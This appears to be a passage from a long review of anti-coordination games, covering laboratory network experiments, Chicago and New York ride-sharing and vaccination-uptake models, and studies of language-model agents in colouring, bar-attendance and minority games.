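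To test the argument, the researchers estimated each student's preferences and compared groups with the right mixture of preferences to groups without it. On the star, counting only students whose preferences were not too strong, groups with the right mixture reached the exact outer-only outcome about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for the other groups. However, the researchers estimated preferences from choices in this same game, so a student who quickly fell into the expected role may have seemed to have suitable preferences for that reason alone. Separate tests of fairness would have made the comparison more convincing.

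They also criticise the earlier experiments because, on uneven networks, almost every theory of how people choose among equilibria predicts that well-connected people will free-ride. This criticism applies to the triangle with two tails. What the students in Innsbruck did is consistent with safety from mistakes, stability and fairness, so that experiment cannot show which of them explains the students' choices.

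### Do identical people split?

In a star network, the person at the center is in a different position from everyone else. All positions in a ring of four are the same, but the theory for effort predicts that two people opposite each other will end up contributing 12 each while the other two contribute nothing.

In the experiment of Rezaei and colleagues, 7.5 per cent of rounds on this ring ended in exactly the alternating pattern, and 3.3 per cent ended with everyone contributing 4. When the researchers allowed each person to be up to two units away from their best response, 17 per cent of rounds fitted the alternating pattern and 28 per cent fitted one in which all four contributed. Even by this looser measure, most groups had not settled on either pattern, and the unstable one, in which everyone contributed, was the more common. Rounds lasted at most 90 seconds, which may have been too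 short for a small difference to grow.

In pairs, any two contributions that add up to 12 are an equilibrium. Of the pairs, 32 per cent chose six each, and 9 per cent reached 12 with an unequal split. When four people all had links to one another, only one round in 120 ended with an equal split, though about a fifth ended with unequal contributions that added up to 12. Pairs can evidently use fairness to pick an outcome, which groups of four struggle to do.

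The colouring experiments give the clearest case of identical people taking opposite roles. On the plain ring, 38 students in identical positions found one of the two alternating patterns in five of six trials. They had three advantages that were absent in the ring of four: they had up to five minutes, a student who still matched a neighbour at the end earned nothing, and both roles paid the same, so nobody lost by giving way.

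The 2016 hawk-dove paper by Benndorf and colleagues comes closest to testing when a whole population splits. It presents a theory of two partly mixed groups and a laboratory experiment in continuous time. As encounters with the other group counted for more, the players' behaviour largely followed the predicted change from a mixture in both groups to a split between them.

### What short, paid games leave untested

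With that exception, each node in these experiments is a single person. In the theory of places, a stable mixture needs enough crowding among the many people who share a node, which a network of single players cannot test. An experiment could test this by putting a dozen people at each of four or more places and varying how much they crowd their own place and neighboring places.

The games with unequal roles also involve free-riding, where a joiner helps the neighbours. In market-entry experiments, joiners get in one another's way, but those games have no network. Shared rides combine crowding with location, and none of the experiments described here tests that combination. People may react differently to crowding than to free-riding, because it is easier to resent a neighbour who profits from one's effort than a stranger who booked the same car.

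Another limitation is that the trials lasted at most five minutes, and the computer usually gave people new neighbours or new positions after each round. Researchers do this so that each round is a fresh test, but it rules out much of what real neighbours do. People who live next to each other for years can take turns, return favours, remember who refused to help, or get used to a role that began by accident. Any of these could make an uneven pattern last longer than it does in a laboratory, or remove it.

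Finally, the players knew the rules and could usually see at once what their neighbours had chosen. By contrast, someone deciding whether to book a shared ride does not see who else is booking, and learns how good the choice was only after the trip.

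## Field records of shared rides and vaccination

City and health records show what people do over years, with their own money and health at stake. But no experimenter assigned these people to their places or fixed their payoffs, so a difference in adoption between two districts may be due to anti-coordination or to differences between their residents.

### New York and Chicago in 2019

Storch and colleagues compared their street network with a year of ride-hailing records from two cities. New Yorkers made more than 250 million requests in 2019, about 700,000 a day, and asked to share in fewer than 18 per cent of them. The Chicago records cover more than 110 million trips, about 300,000 a day.

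The model predicts that shared requests grow in proportion to demand where the discount outweighs the inconvenience, and level off where it does not. Storch and colleagues looked for both patterns by plotting the rate of shared requests against the rate of all requests for each of New York's taxi zones and Chicago's 77 community areas.

In quiet areas, shared requests grow roughly in proportion to demand, making up about 20 per cent of all requests in New York and 40 per cent in Chicago. With identical users, the model would give 100 per cent. Storch and colleagues suggest that the remaining passengers dislike riding with others too much for the discount to matter, or never consider sharing. That is plausible, but the 20 and 40 per cent come from the data, and the model does not explain them.

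Busy areas differ widely in how often passengers share rides. The four New York zones with the most ride requests are the East Village, Crown Heights North, and John F. Kennedy and LaGuardia airports. Sharing is common from the first two but rare from the airports, although thousands of people leaving one spot should be easy to pair. In Alphabet City, about one request in three is for a shared ride, compared with one in nine around Times Square.

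Chicago's data most closely match the model's ceiling on shared requests. The Lower West Side, Hyde Park, Uptown, the Near South Side and O'Hare airport have about the same number of shared requests despite differences in total demand, so they form a flat branch on the plot. No busy area reaches the 40 per cent sharing rate of the quiet ones. Seven large downtown zones, with up to 50 requests a minute, lie in between, probably because each combines many kinds of passengers.

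But each point on the flat branch is a different area, while the model describes what happens when demand rises in one area and its passengers' tastes stay the same. Suppose one area has four requests a minute and another has eight, and one request a minute is shared in each. The plot would look the same whether sharing had reached its ceiling in both areas or people in the second were half as willing to share.

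Comparing one area at different times of day matches the model more closely. In New York, the shared fraction in a zone typically varied by less than two percentage points between morning, midday and evening, although total demand was higher in the evening. Storch and colleagues take this as a sign that the system has settled. But it also fits their model slightly poorly, because higher demand should lower the shared fraction in a zone at its ceiling. The evidence is weak either way. Their evening window lasted nine hours and the others four, so higher total demand need not mean more requests per minute. Passengers may also judge sharing by their average experience at all hours.

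The records give better support to the model's assumptions. For trips of about 10 km in New York, shared rides took 31.5 minutes on average and single rides took 26.4. In Chicago, they took 23.0 and 20.1 minutes. People in Chicago's poorer areas shared more, as one would expect if the discount matters to them. In New York, income made little difference above $50,000 per person.

Storch and colleagues think socio-economic differences are the main influence on where people share rides. At the airports, for example, someone who has just paid for a flight may not care much about a taxi discount. They claim only that the records from the two cities are consistent with their model, and the records don't support a stronger claim.

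### A tax that widened the discount

Chicago also had a decline in 2019 that the averages don't show. *Can a New Tax on Uber and Lyft Rides in Chicago Change Commuting Habits?*, an article from the American environmental group NRDC, cites a Reuters investigation that found that fares rose that year for shared rides but not for single ones.

Then the city changed the prices itself. On 6 January 2020 it replaced a flat fee of $0.72 per ride-hailing trip with a tax that favours sharing. The City of Chicago wanted to reduce congestion downtown, where passengers requested 77 per cent of trips as single rides. Zheng, Meredith-Karam and colleagues, in *Impacts of congestion pricing on ride-hailing ridership*, list the new rates:

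| Trip | Single ride | Shared ride |
|---|---|---|
| To or from downtown, weekdays 6 am to 10 pm | $3.00 | $1.25 |
| Other trips | $1.25 | $0.65 |

Trips to or from the airports and two other special zones cost $5 more. Leccese (2025), in *The Effects of Targeted Platform Taxes*, found that the companies passed the whole tax on to passengers. The price of an average unshared trip downtown rose from about $19.20 to $21.50, while the price of a shared trip rose by about $0.72, so the discount for sharing grew by roughly $1.60.

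Leccese compared the weeks around the change with the same weeks a year earlier, which removes the usual January swing. Zheng and colleagues compared downtown districts with districts less than a kilometre outside the taxed area. The two methods agree closely on single rides and less closely on shared ones:

| Change in downtown pickups due to the tax | Leccese | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
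| Shared rides | +25.6% | +16.4% |
| Single rides | −10.6% | −11% |

These figures measure the change against what would have happened without the tax. Actual shared pickups in the downtown districts that Zheng and colleagues studied fell from an average of 422 a day per district before the tax to 330 after it. Before the tax began, downtown sharing was already about 42 per cent lower than in the previous winter, by Leccese's estimates. Zheng and colleagues estimate that there would have been about 69 fewer shared pickups a day per district without the tax. Estimates using other control groups ranged from 57 to 72, but all these estimates assume that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line.

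Leccese estimates that single rides outside downtown fell by about 14 per cent. He writes in his abstract that shared rides fell there too, but the estimated fall is under 2 per cent and could easily be due to chance.

The response to the tax shows that price affects whether people share. It does not show anti-coordination, because passengers who ignore how many others share would also respond to a bigger discount. Sharing did not jump from low to high, but the street-network model with varied tastes would not predict a jump.

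Testing for interaction would require passengers whose own price stays the same while the number of people sharing around them changes. The Chicago tax may have produced such cases. For example, passengers whose trips avoided downtown did not pay the surcharge but could be matched with people who did. Extra sharing by the surcharged passengers should reduce sharing by the others if deterrence dominates, and increase it if easier matching dominates. Neither study makes this comparison, which would have to account for the smaller tax changes outside downtown.

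Zheng and colleagues found that the tax encouraged sharing more outside rush hours than during them, and less on trips between downtown and the South Side than on trips to other regions. The rush-hour difference could arise because commuters have to be on time, even if passengers don't influence one another.

### The service stops and starts again

The pandemic led Uber and Lyft to suspend shared rides in Chicago in March 2020, ten weeks after the tax began, which ended the experiment. Lyft brought shared rides back in July 2022 and ended them permanently in May 2023, while Uber began to reintroduce a shared service in August 2022.

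Allahyari and Peiravian (2025), in *Application of Integrated Geospatial Analysis and Machine Learning*, compared Chicago in 2019 and 2023. They counted only the requests that the company matched with another passenger, so their percentages are lower than those for requests:

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips analysed | 66 million | 43 million |
| Matched shared trips | 16% | 2.91% |

The ring-city model predicts that, when two outcomes are stable, a service that restarts from nothing will stay small. But the model holds conditions constant, and conditions in Chicago changed a great deal. More people worked from home, some had become wary of sitting next to strangers, and one of the two companies left. The year's average also may not describe a settled state, because the shared fraction dropped sharply in April 2023 and then climbed to its highest level by the end of the year.

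The restart is more useful for testing whether chance decided which districts shared before the pandemic. If it had, starting again from zero could have produced a different map, but the broad pattern was the same in both years. Sharing was most common in the south and west of the city and least common at the airports and in the north and east, where demand is highest. The percentage of non-white residents was the best predictor both times, and people in lower-income areas shared more. Lasting differences between districts explain this better than symmetry breaking does. However, passengers' habits might have survived the two-year gap, and patterns between neighbouring streets could have changed without showing up at this scale.

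Allahyari and Peiravian also trained a machine-learning model on each district's residents, crime, jobs and transport, but not on sharing in neighbouring districts. On districts left out of the training, it accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in 2019 and 85 per cent in 2023. These figures are probably too high, because a randomly chosen test district usually has neighbours in the training data, and neighbouring districts tend to resemble each other. They are therefore probably weaker evidence against influence between districts than they seem. Allahyari and Peiravian acknowledge that their model leaves out spillovers between districts.

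### Why voluntary vaccination stops short

With vaccination, the incentive to join falls through free-riding, because people who stay out benefit when others join. Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction p of the population has had a fully effective vaccine, one case infects R0(1 − p) others. An outbreak shrinks when this is below one, which means that p is above

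1 − 1/R0.

One person with measles infects 10 to 20 others in a fully susceptible population, so the herd-immunity threshold for measles is 90 to 95 per cent.

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, asked whether self-interested parents would vaccinate enough children to reach the coverage threshold at which a disease dies out. Let r be the perceived risk of the vaccine divided by the perceived risk of the disease for someone who catches it. Let π(p) be the chance that an unvaccinated child eventually catches the disease when coverage is p. A parent who cares only about their own child vaccinates if π(p) is greater than r. At or above the threshold, π(p) is zero, so any perceived vaccine risk is a reason to refuse. Coverage that high therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

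How far short it stops depends on π(p). Take a disease that circulates permanently in a population of constant size, where children either get the vaccine at birth or never do. For the number of cases to hold steady, each case must infect exactly one other person, so a fraction 1/R0 of the population must be susceptible. Suppose also that the risk of dying from other causes is the same for everyone. Then for every 100 births there are 100 deaths, of which 100/R0 are of people who were still susceptible. But 100(1 − p) of the newborns started out susceptible. The rest of them must have caught the disease, which gives

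π(p) = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to r gives the equilibrium coverage,

p* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r)),

or zero if r is so high that nobody wants the vaccine:

| Perceived relative risk of the vaccine, r | Coverage if R0 = 5 | Coverage if R0 = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Herd-immunity threshold, for comparison | 80.0% | 93.33% |
| 0.01 | 79.8% | 93.27% |
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 86.7% |
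| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

When parents act selfishly, vaccination coverage always falls short of the herd immunity threshold, but only slightly if they think the vaccine is much safer than the disease. If a country's coverage is far below the threshold, there must be a further explanation, such as exaggerated fear of the vaccine or difficulty getting it.

*Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (2018) compares equilibrium vaccination coverage with the coverage that minimises the total cost of vaccination and illness. It proves that, in a model of seasonal outbreaks, the equilibrium is lower whenever the vaccine costs no more than the expected loss from infection in an unvaccinated population. This is the same kind of underprovision as with Schelling's tow cables.

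### Scares and slow recoveries

Bauch and Earn conclude that a vaccine scare tends to reduce uptake more for diseases with a higher R0. In the formula, this is true if the scare stops vaccination altogether, because coverage then falls to zero from 93 per cent when R0 is 15 and from 80 per cent when R0 is 5. If a milder scare raises r from 0.01 to 0.5, coverage falls less at the higher R0, by about 7 percentage points compared with 20 at the lower.

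They also find that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if people come to see the vaccine as much safer again. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) gives the reason, which is that the incentive to vaccinate shrinks as coverage approaches its equilibrium. With R0 at 15, the risk to an unvaccinated child falls like this:

| Coverage | Chance that an unvaccinated child catches the disease |
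|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 93% | 5% |

Risk falls little over the first 80 percentage points of coverage and mostly over the last few. The laboratory study *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* uses a curve of the same shape. Its players choose simultaneously whether to pay for a vaccine, and the risk of infection falls faster and faster as coverage rises, until it reaches zero at a critical level.

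The shape also affects where a researcher should look for free-riding. The risk to an unvaccinated child falls by about a quarter of a percentage point when coverage rises from 50 to 51 per cent, but by about 12 points when it rises from 92 to 93 per cent. Even perfectly selfish parents would hardly react to each other at 50 per cent coverage, so a researcher who found no free-riding there would learn little about what happens near the threshold.

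### When infection travels along contacts

The results so far assume that everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. *Prediction of vaccination coverage level in the heterogeneous mixing population* (2024) recounts a proof that when the population is divided into groups that mix unevenly, the equilibrium is no longer unique, but self-interested people still do not reach herd immunity.

A full contact network can change the second result too. Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, simulated 5,000 people, ten of them initially infected, with an average of ten contacts each. Every day, each unvaccinated person decided whether to get the vaccine based on how many of their contacts were visibly ill. An ill contact had a 2 per cent chance per day of passing on the disease, which killed 30 per cent of those who caught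 it. The vaccine worked 95 per cent of the time, and people believed it killed one in 1,000.

With these numbers, a single ill contact is enough to persuade someone to get vaccinated. Waiting a day carries a 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6 per cent risk of fatal infection. The vaccine removes nearly all of that risk and adds only 0.1 per cent. People around each case therefore get vaccinated, the disease runs out of people to infect, and the outbreak stops while most of the population is still unvaccinated.

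Perisic and Bauch then gave people more contacts and lowered the chance of infection per contact, so that the overall risk stayed the same. With 100 contacts, the daily risk of death from one ill contact was 0.06 per cent, less than the risk from the vaccine, so people waited to get vaccinated until a second contact fell ill. Some caught the disease in the meantime. Beyond a certain number of contacts, these delays let the disease spread across the whole network. Many people fell ill and many got vaccinated, much as in models without a network.

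Perisic and Bauch use this to explain how the world eradicated smallpox by 1980 although vaccination was voluntary in many places. Smallpox usually requires prolonged face-to-face contact to spread, while measles can linger in the air. The explanation fits, but vaccination was compulsory in some of the Indian states where smallpox persisted, so self-interest was not the only reason people were vaccinated. The model also covers a single outbreak of a disease that people can see coming, which is very different from a parent's decision about a routine childhood vaccine.

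### Do people free-ride on other people's vaccinations?

During two well-documented vaccine scares in England and Wales, uptake fell for the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine in the 1970s and later for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR). *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (2012) tests a model on coverage and disease records from both scares. In the model, parents weigh the vaccine's risk against the current level of disease and learn from one another. The model fits the coverage data from both scares and can predict later coverage to a significant extent.

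This is evidence for a link between disease and uptake, but a flexible model can fit two episodes even if its explanation is wrong. The researchers had to choose a curve for how perceived vaccine risk rose and fell, because nobody had measured it from year to year. Parents who return to vaccination after a scare may be reacting to more disease or may have stopped worrying about the vaccine, and these are hard to tell apart in a national record because both can happen at once. Comparing districts with and without an outbreak would help separate them, since parents in both would have seen the same national news.

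A reaction to disease is also weaker evidence of free-riding than it may seem. Someone who gets vaccinated when a neighbour falls ill is responding to danger, whereas a free-rider skips the vaccine because the neighbours have taken it. In the models, both responses come from the same calculation, because vaccinated neighbours reduce the danger. But real parents may see news of an outbreak without knowing how many local children are vaccinated. A researcher could test for free-riding by telling randomly chosen parents the true local coverage and seeing whether those who learn that it is high become less likely to vaccinate.

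### What a map can show

If joiners deter their next-door neighbours, adjacent places should differ. Imitation makes them more alike, and so does sorting, where people with similar incomes or tastes live near one another. Spatial correlation measures how alike neighbours are. To calculate it, researchers subtract the average adoption rate from each place's rate, multiply the differences for each pair of neighbours, average the products, and divide by the average squared difference. The score is positive when neighbours tend to be alike and negative when they tend to differ.

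For 12 places in a ring, of which six join, two simple patterns give these scores:

| Pattern | Next-door places | Opposite places | What can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining and staying out alternate | −1 | +1 | Deterrence between next-door places |
| One block of six joins | +0.67 | −1 | Imitation, sorting, or deterrence between distant places |

If the six joiners were placed at random, the next-door score would average about −0.09.

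A strongly negative score is more informative than a positive one because it is hard to explain by imitation or sorting. It could still arise if places alternate in some other respect, such as shops on one street and homes on the next. A positive score is consistent with almost any mechanism, including anti-coordination. In the ring-shaped city, long-range deterrence produced a single block of sharers, the kind of cluster that usually suggests imitation.

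Checking more distant pairs of places does not solve the problem. Differences from an average add up to zero, so if nearby places are alike, some places further apart must differ. A city with a rich side and a poor side would have the same scores as the block in the table.

Vaccinated people can also cluster when people free-ride. If a disease mixes freely across a city, free-riding determines the city's total coverage but not where the vaccinated people live. With R0 at 15 and r at 0.5, total coverage settles at 86.7 per cent. Every district could have that coverage, or nine of ten equal districts could have 92 per cent and the other 39 per cent. In Perisic and Bauch's contact network, people who share an ill contact all get vaccinated, so vaccinated people cluster around the cases even though each would rather rely on others.

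Negative scores are easy to miss. Three city zones often meet at a corner, and three mutual neighbours cannot all be opposites of one another, so the next-door score cannot fall below −0.5 on a regular map of hexagonal zones. Large zones also hide alternation, because a district with both sharing and non-sharing streets looks average.

Maps of shared rides usually show where trips began, as Allahyari and Peiravian's does, but in the ride-sharing models the split in sharing is between destinations reached from the same origin. A better test would fix one origin, predict sharing at each destination from income, distance and other known differences, and look for a pattern in what those differences do not explain. Storch and colleagues mapped destinations for single origins and found complicated patterns, but they did not first remove the effects of these differences.

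Even then, a leftover cluster might reflect some taste that nobody measured. Comparing Chicago's leftover differences in 2019 and 2023 offers a check, because the service stopped completely in between. If chance and deterrence produced the 2019 differences, the two years' patterns should bear little relation to each other, whereas if unmeasured tastes did, the same destinations should stand out again. A match would be ambiguous, because habit could also bring back the old pattern. But a clear mismatch at destinations whose residents had hardly changed would be the best sign so far of symmetry breaking in a real city.

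## Experiments with language-model agents

Field records can hardly isolate symmetry breaking because two districts of a real city always differ in some way, whereas copies of a computer program can be identical. A large language model is a program that uses patterns from a huge amount of text to reply to a prompt, and it becomes an agent when someone lets it make decisions. Ten agents that run the same model and get the same prompt differ only through chance in how the model picks each word. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance there is, and at the lowest setting the ten replies are nearly the same.

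Identical players who follow the same deterministic rule keep making the same choice as each other, and copies of a model come close to being such players. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measures how close they come using the agreement rate, the probability that two independent replies match. If a model gives reply i with probability p_i, its agreement rate with a copy of itself is the sum of the squared p_i. A model that always gives the same reply always matches its copy. The lowest rate two independent copies can reach is 1/n, when the model spreads its replies evenly over n options, so the minimum for a yes-or-no choice is one half.

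The researchers put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a flower, to 16 models and to 301 people in the United States. Some were simply asked for an answer, some would earn a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and some for giving a different one. The people could win a real dollar, while the models only read about a reward. The agreement rates were:

| | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
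|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models responded to the rewards in the right direction, but when the answers should have differed, copies of the same model still matched about seven times as often as people did. The results varied a lot between models. Gemma 3 27B matched its copy 93 per cent of the time in this condition, while DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11 per cent of the time.

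The models could list many valid answers when asked, so a shortage of answers was not the cause. Their written reasoning was usually sensible, and often concluded that an obscure answer would be safest. But choosing an obscure city doesn't help if the copy reasons its way to the same one. People probably find it easier to choose different answers because they have lived in different places and remember different things.

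### Rings with an odd number of agents

In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) placed agents on rings of 3, 5 and 11 nodes and gave them two colours to choose from. The researchers prompted each agent to avoid its neighbours' colours and offered no other payoff. On an odd ring at least one pair of neighbours must match, so the best possible state has one conflict. The agents chose simultaneously in each of 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each set-up five times. Each agent saw its own and its neighbours' past colours, and could write a private note that went into its next prompt.

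A group scored 0 if it stayed as bad as it began and 100 if it was in the best state throughout:

| Rule | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Random colours | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| Simple rule that updates with probability 0.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |

GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, almost never stopped switching in step. Three other models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, also got stuck. The stronger o3 did escape, but its scores on the two shorter rings were barely above those for random colours. Random colours avoid a triangle of one colour three-quarters of the time, so a high score there takes no insight. The model clearly beat chance only on the ring of 11, and even there the simple rule with random timing did better.

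o3's advantage over all the random rules was that it stayed in a good state more reliably once it had found one. The number of conflicts rose in at most about 1 per cent of its rounds, compared with 7 to 12 per cent for the two versions of the simple rule. However, this measure can be misleading. GPT-4.1 Nano got the same stability score as o3 on the triangle, because a group that switches in step forever cannot add conflicts.

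The agents' notes show how o3 stopped switching in unison. In one run on the ring of five, all the agents planned at first to pick whichever colour their neighbours were not using, and they switched back and forth together. By the third round, three of them had written notes about waiting before switching, and they kept their colours while the other two switched. One round later, only one conflict remained. Waiting worked because the agents did not all adopt it at once. If all five had written the same note in the same round, they would have waited and then switched together.

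Students in an experiment by Kearns and colleagues did well on a similar task, solving the plain two-colour ring in five of six trials. But they could change colour whenever they liked, so small differences in reaction time helped them coordinate, help that the agents did not have.

### Agents that can talk to their neighbours

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) let agents send written messages to their neighbours for several rounds before making a final choice. It tested ten models on 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Some networks had hubs, some had mostly local links with a few long-distance ones, and some linked nearby points on a map. A trial counted as solved only if every agent's choice met the task's requirements.

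In the colouring task, the number of colours was one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent had, so agents choosing one at a time always have a free colour and cannot fail. In another task, agents had to pick a group of coordinators so that every link had a coordinator on at least one end and no coordinator was redundant. The agents who are not coordinators correspond to the joiners in the best-shot game, because no two of them are neighbours and no coordinator could be added to the group without being next to one of them. Solving the task therefore means finding an equilibrium of the game that Charness and colleagues tested on students, although the agents had no payoffs of their own. In a third task, all agents had to settle on the same number, 0 or 1.

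| Model | Differ from every neighbour | Pick coordinators | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 50% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 27% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 22% | 99% |

As with the open questions, agreeing was much easier than differing. The comparison is slightly unfair because the number of message rounds varied, but GPT-4.1 mini's gap, 99 per cent against 5 per cent, is too large for that to explain.

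In the transcripts, the agents failed in several ways. Sometimes they agreed on a plan too late to carry it out. Sometimes an agent settled on a plan at the start and never told anyone. Agents also tended to accept whatever their neighbours wrote, including mistakes about the shape of the network. But some agents noticed that two of their neighbours had chosen the same colour and helped them fix it.

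Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of up to 100 agents, and its success rate fell to nearly zero. Some of this fall comes from the scoring, which counts a network as a success only if no link has a clash. If each link independently had a 1 per cent chance of a clash, a network with 32 links would be free of clashes 72 per cent of the time and one with 200 links only 13 per cent of the time, even though the agents dealt with each neighbour equally well in both.

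Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, gave the agents parts of a standard algorithm to follow. In this algorithm, agents propose colours, settle clashes with a tie-breaking rule and then commit. They used 15 networks of 16 agents. Their error score is based on the logarithm of the squared number of clashes, and the table converts the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash back into a rough number of clashing links:

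| What the agents received | Clashing links |
|---|---|
| The task only | 2.5 |
| An outline of the whole procedure | 1.4 |
| The complete algorithm | 1.1 |
| The individual steps, described in words | 0.9 |
| The individual steps, in semi-formal code | 0.6 |
| No model, just a program running the algorithm | 0 |

Every kind of guidance helped, though 15 networks are too few to rank the kinds with confidence. One of the individual steps tells an agent to pick at random among the colours still available, which copies of a model tend not to do by themselves. Guidance also helped Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, but made little difference to Qwen 2.5 7B. In the coordinator task, Gemini's errors were worse with the complete algorithm than with no guidance. An ordinary program solved every one of these colouring problems, so a designer who already knows the right algorithm has little reason to have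 a language model carry it out.

### Who sees whom at the bar

In Arthur's El Farol problem, any forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes early simulations in which each simulated person used forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the past month", and judged them by their results. Attendance fluctuated around 60 per cent, the level at which the bar became crowded. Because people used different rules, some expected a crowd while others expected an empty bar.

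In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical copies of Qwen 2.5 7B choose whether to go to a bar in each of 20 rounds. Going was worth 10 if at most six of the ten went and −2 if more did, and staying home was worth 1. Every agent was told the previous round's attendance. They then added links through which one agent could see another's past choices. The links changed only what agents knew, and the payoff from going still depended on everyone at the bar.

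The study adds up all ten agents' payoffs and counts each round 5 per cent less than the one before. On that scale, the agents' results (averages of 12 runs) compare with some simple alternatives as follows. The alternatives are calculations from the payoffs, not conditions that Ilami and Heydari ran:

| Group | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Exactly six go every round | 821 |
| Everyone tosses a fair coin | 510 |
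| Agents with 25 links | 196 |
| Agents with no links | 192 |
| Agents with 70 links | 154 |
| Everyone stays home | 128 |
| Agents with all 90 links | 125 |

A few links did not reduce payoffs, but agents who could see everyone earned no more than if they had all stayed home, which would have given a total of 128. The mixed equilibrium, in which each agent goes with a probability of about 0.71, gives the same total, because an agent who is indifferent between going and staying must expect to earn 1 either way.

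The agents tended to move away from the choices they had just seen others make. This is reasonable for one agent, but when ten agents with the same information do it together, an empty bar follows a full one. Total earnings also depended on which agents could see which. With 40 links, agents in a network built around hubs earned 163, while agents in two tight groups with little contact between them earned 110. Both totals were below that of agents with no links.

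The set-up partly explains the low totals. The prompt described going to the bar as "usually the better choice", and the researchers had used pilot runs to choose a capacity and wording that produced swings in attendance. The comparison between more and fewer links is fairer because the prompt was otherwise the same, but it covers only one small model and one anti-coordination game.

### A bar on a grid

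Takata and colleagues placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random points on a 50 by 50 grid with a bar in the middle. They gave the agents no payoffs and did not tell them to visit the bar. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, send a short message to agents within a distance of five, and write a memory for its next prompt. Agents inside the bar learned from the prompt whether it was comfortable, and it stopped being comfortable once 12 agents were there.

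In all ten runs the number inside climbed to about 12 and then settled slightly above it. Agents inside reacted to the crowd, choosing to stay put 77 per cent of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42 per cent when it was not. Some who left said they were making room. Those who had been inside longest before the bar filled up were the least likely to leave.

Agents outside also stayed put more often when the bar was crowded, 81 per cent of the time compared with 39 per cent when it was not. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for space, but a more likely reason is that the bar was crowded late in each run, when most of the agents heading for it were already inside. Agents outside could learn that the bar was crowded only from someone who had left, because the prompt never told them and messages did not pass between inside and outside.

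These agents started in different places, met different agents and kept different memories. They were therefore no longer identical, which is probably why they avoided the all-or-nothing swings of identical players. Wording also influenced the agents' behavior. When the researchers changed the word "bar" to "library" but kept the rules the same, the agents stopped gathering in groups before they went in. Adoption by such agents can therefore depend on what the shared good is called as well as on how crowded it gets.

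### Worse than tossing coins?

Mori and Johnson (2026) judge language-model agents more harshly in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. In each round of their 43 runs, three or four agents decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Mori and Johnson compared the agents with a random rule under which each agent requests with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, which is one half for four agents and a capacity of two.

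Their payoffs were +1 for requesting when there was enough for everyone who asked, +1 for holding back when there was not, and −1 otherwise. These payoffs encourage too many requests. If two of the other three agents request, the fourth loses either way. Requesting causes an overload, and holding back counts as a missed chance. Self-interested players who randomise would therefore each request about 65 per cent of the time, which would overload the system more often than coin tosses do:

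| Four agents, capacity two | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 31% |
| Smaller models | 54% |
| Mixed equilibrium for these payoffs | 57% |
| Larger models | 73% |

The smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) thus did about as badly as self-interested players would. Mori and Johnson compared the agents with coin tosses because that is the right comparison for an operator who wants to avoid overloads, but they told the agents to maximise their own payoffs. The larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did worse than both self-interested players and coin tosses would. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in other ways, including the agents' personalities, so model size may not be the cause.

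The personality given to the agents made a large difference to how often they overloaded the system. With three larger models and a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds, contrarians in 70 per cent, and optimists in 89 per cent. The three contrarians were each told to be different from the others, but they all got the same instruction for how to do so.

Mori and Johnson also report that the agents formed three "tribes", which requested often, moderately or rarely. That claim needs caution because they set their sorting method to find three groups, and it would have returned three for almost any data. For the agents that rarely requested, the longest wait for a unit averaged more than 70 rounds. Permanent roles can solve an anti-coordination game, but here they left some agents with almost nothing, and the system was still often overloaded.

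None of these studies had people play the same bar game. But Mori and Johnson cite experiments by Chmura and Pitz in which human players also swung between extremes and rarely settled at an equilibrium, so people can do badly at El Farol too.

### When everyone has the better model

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the bar problem to the minority game, in which an odd number of players each choose one of two sides and those on the smaller side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, used the game to study what a better model is worth once competitors have it too. Eleven agents played 100 rounds, scoring +1 or −1 in each, and each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

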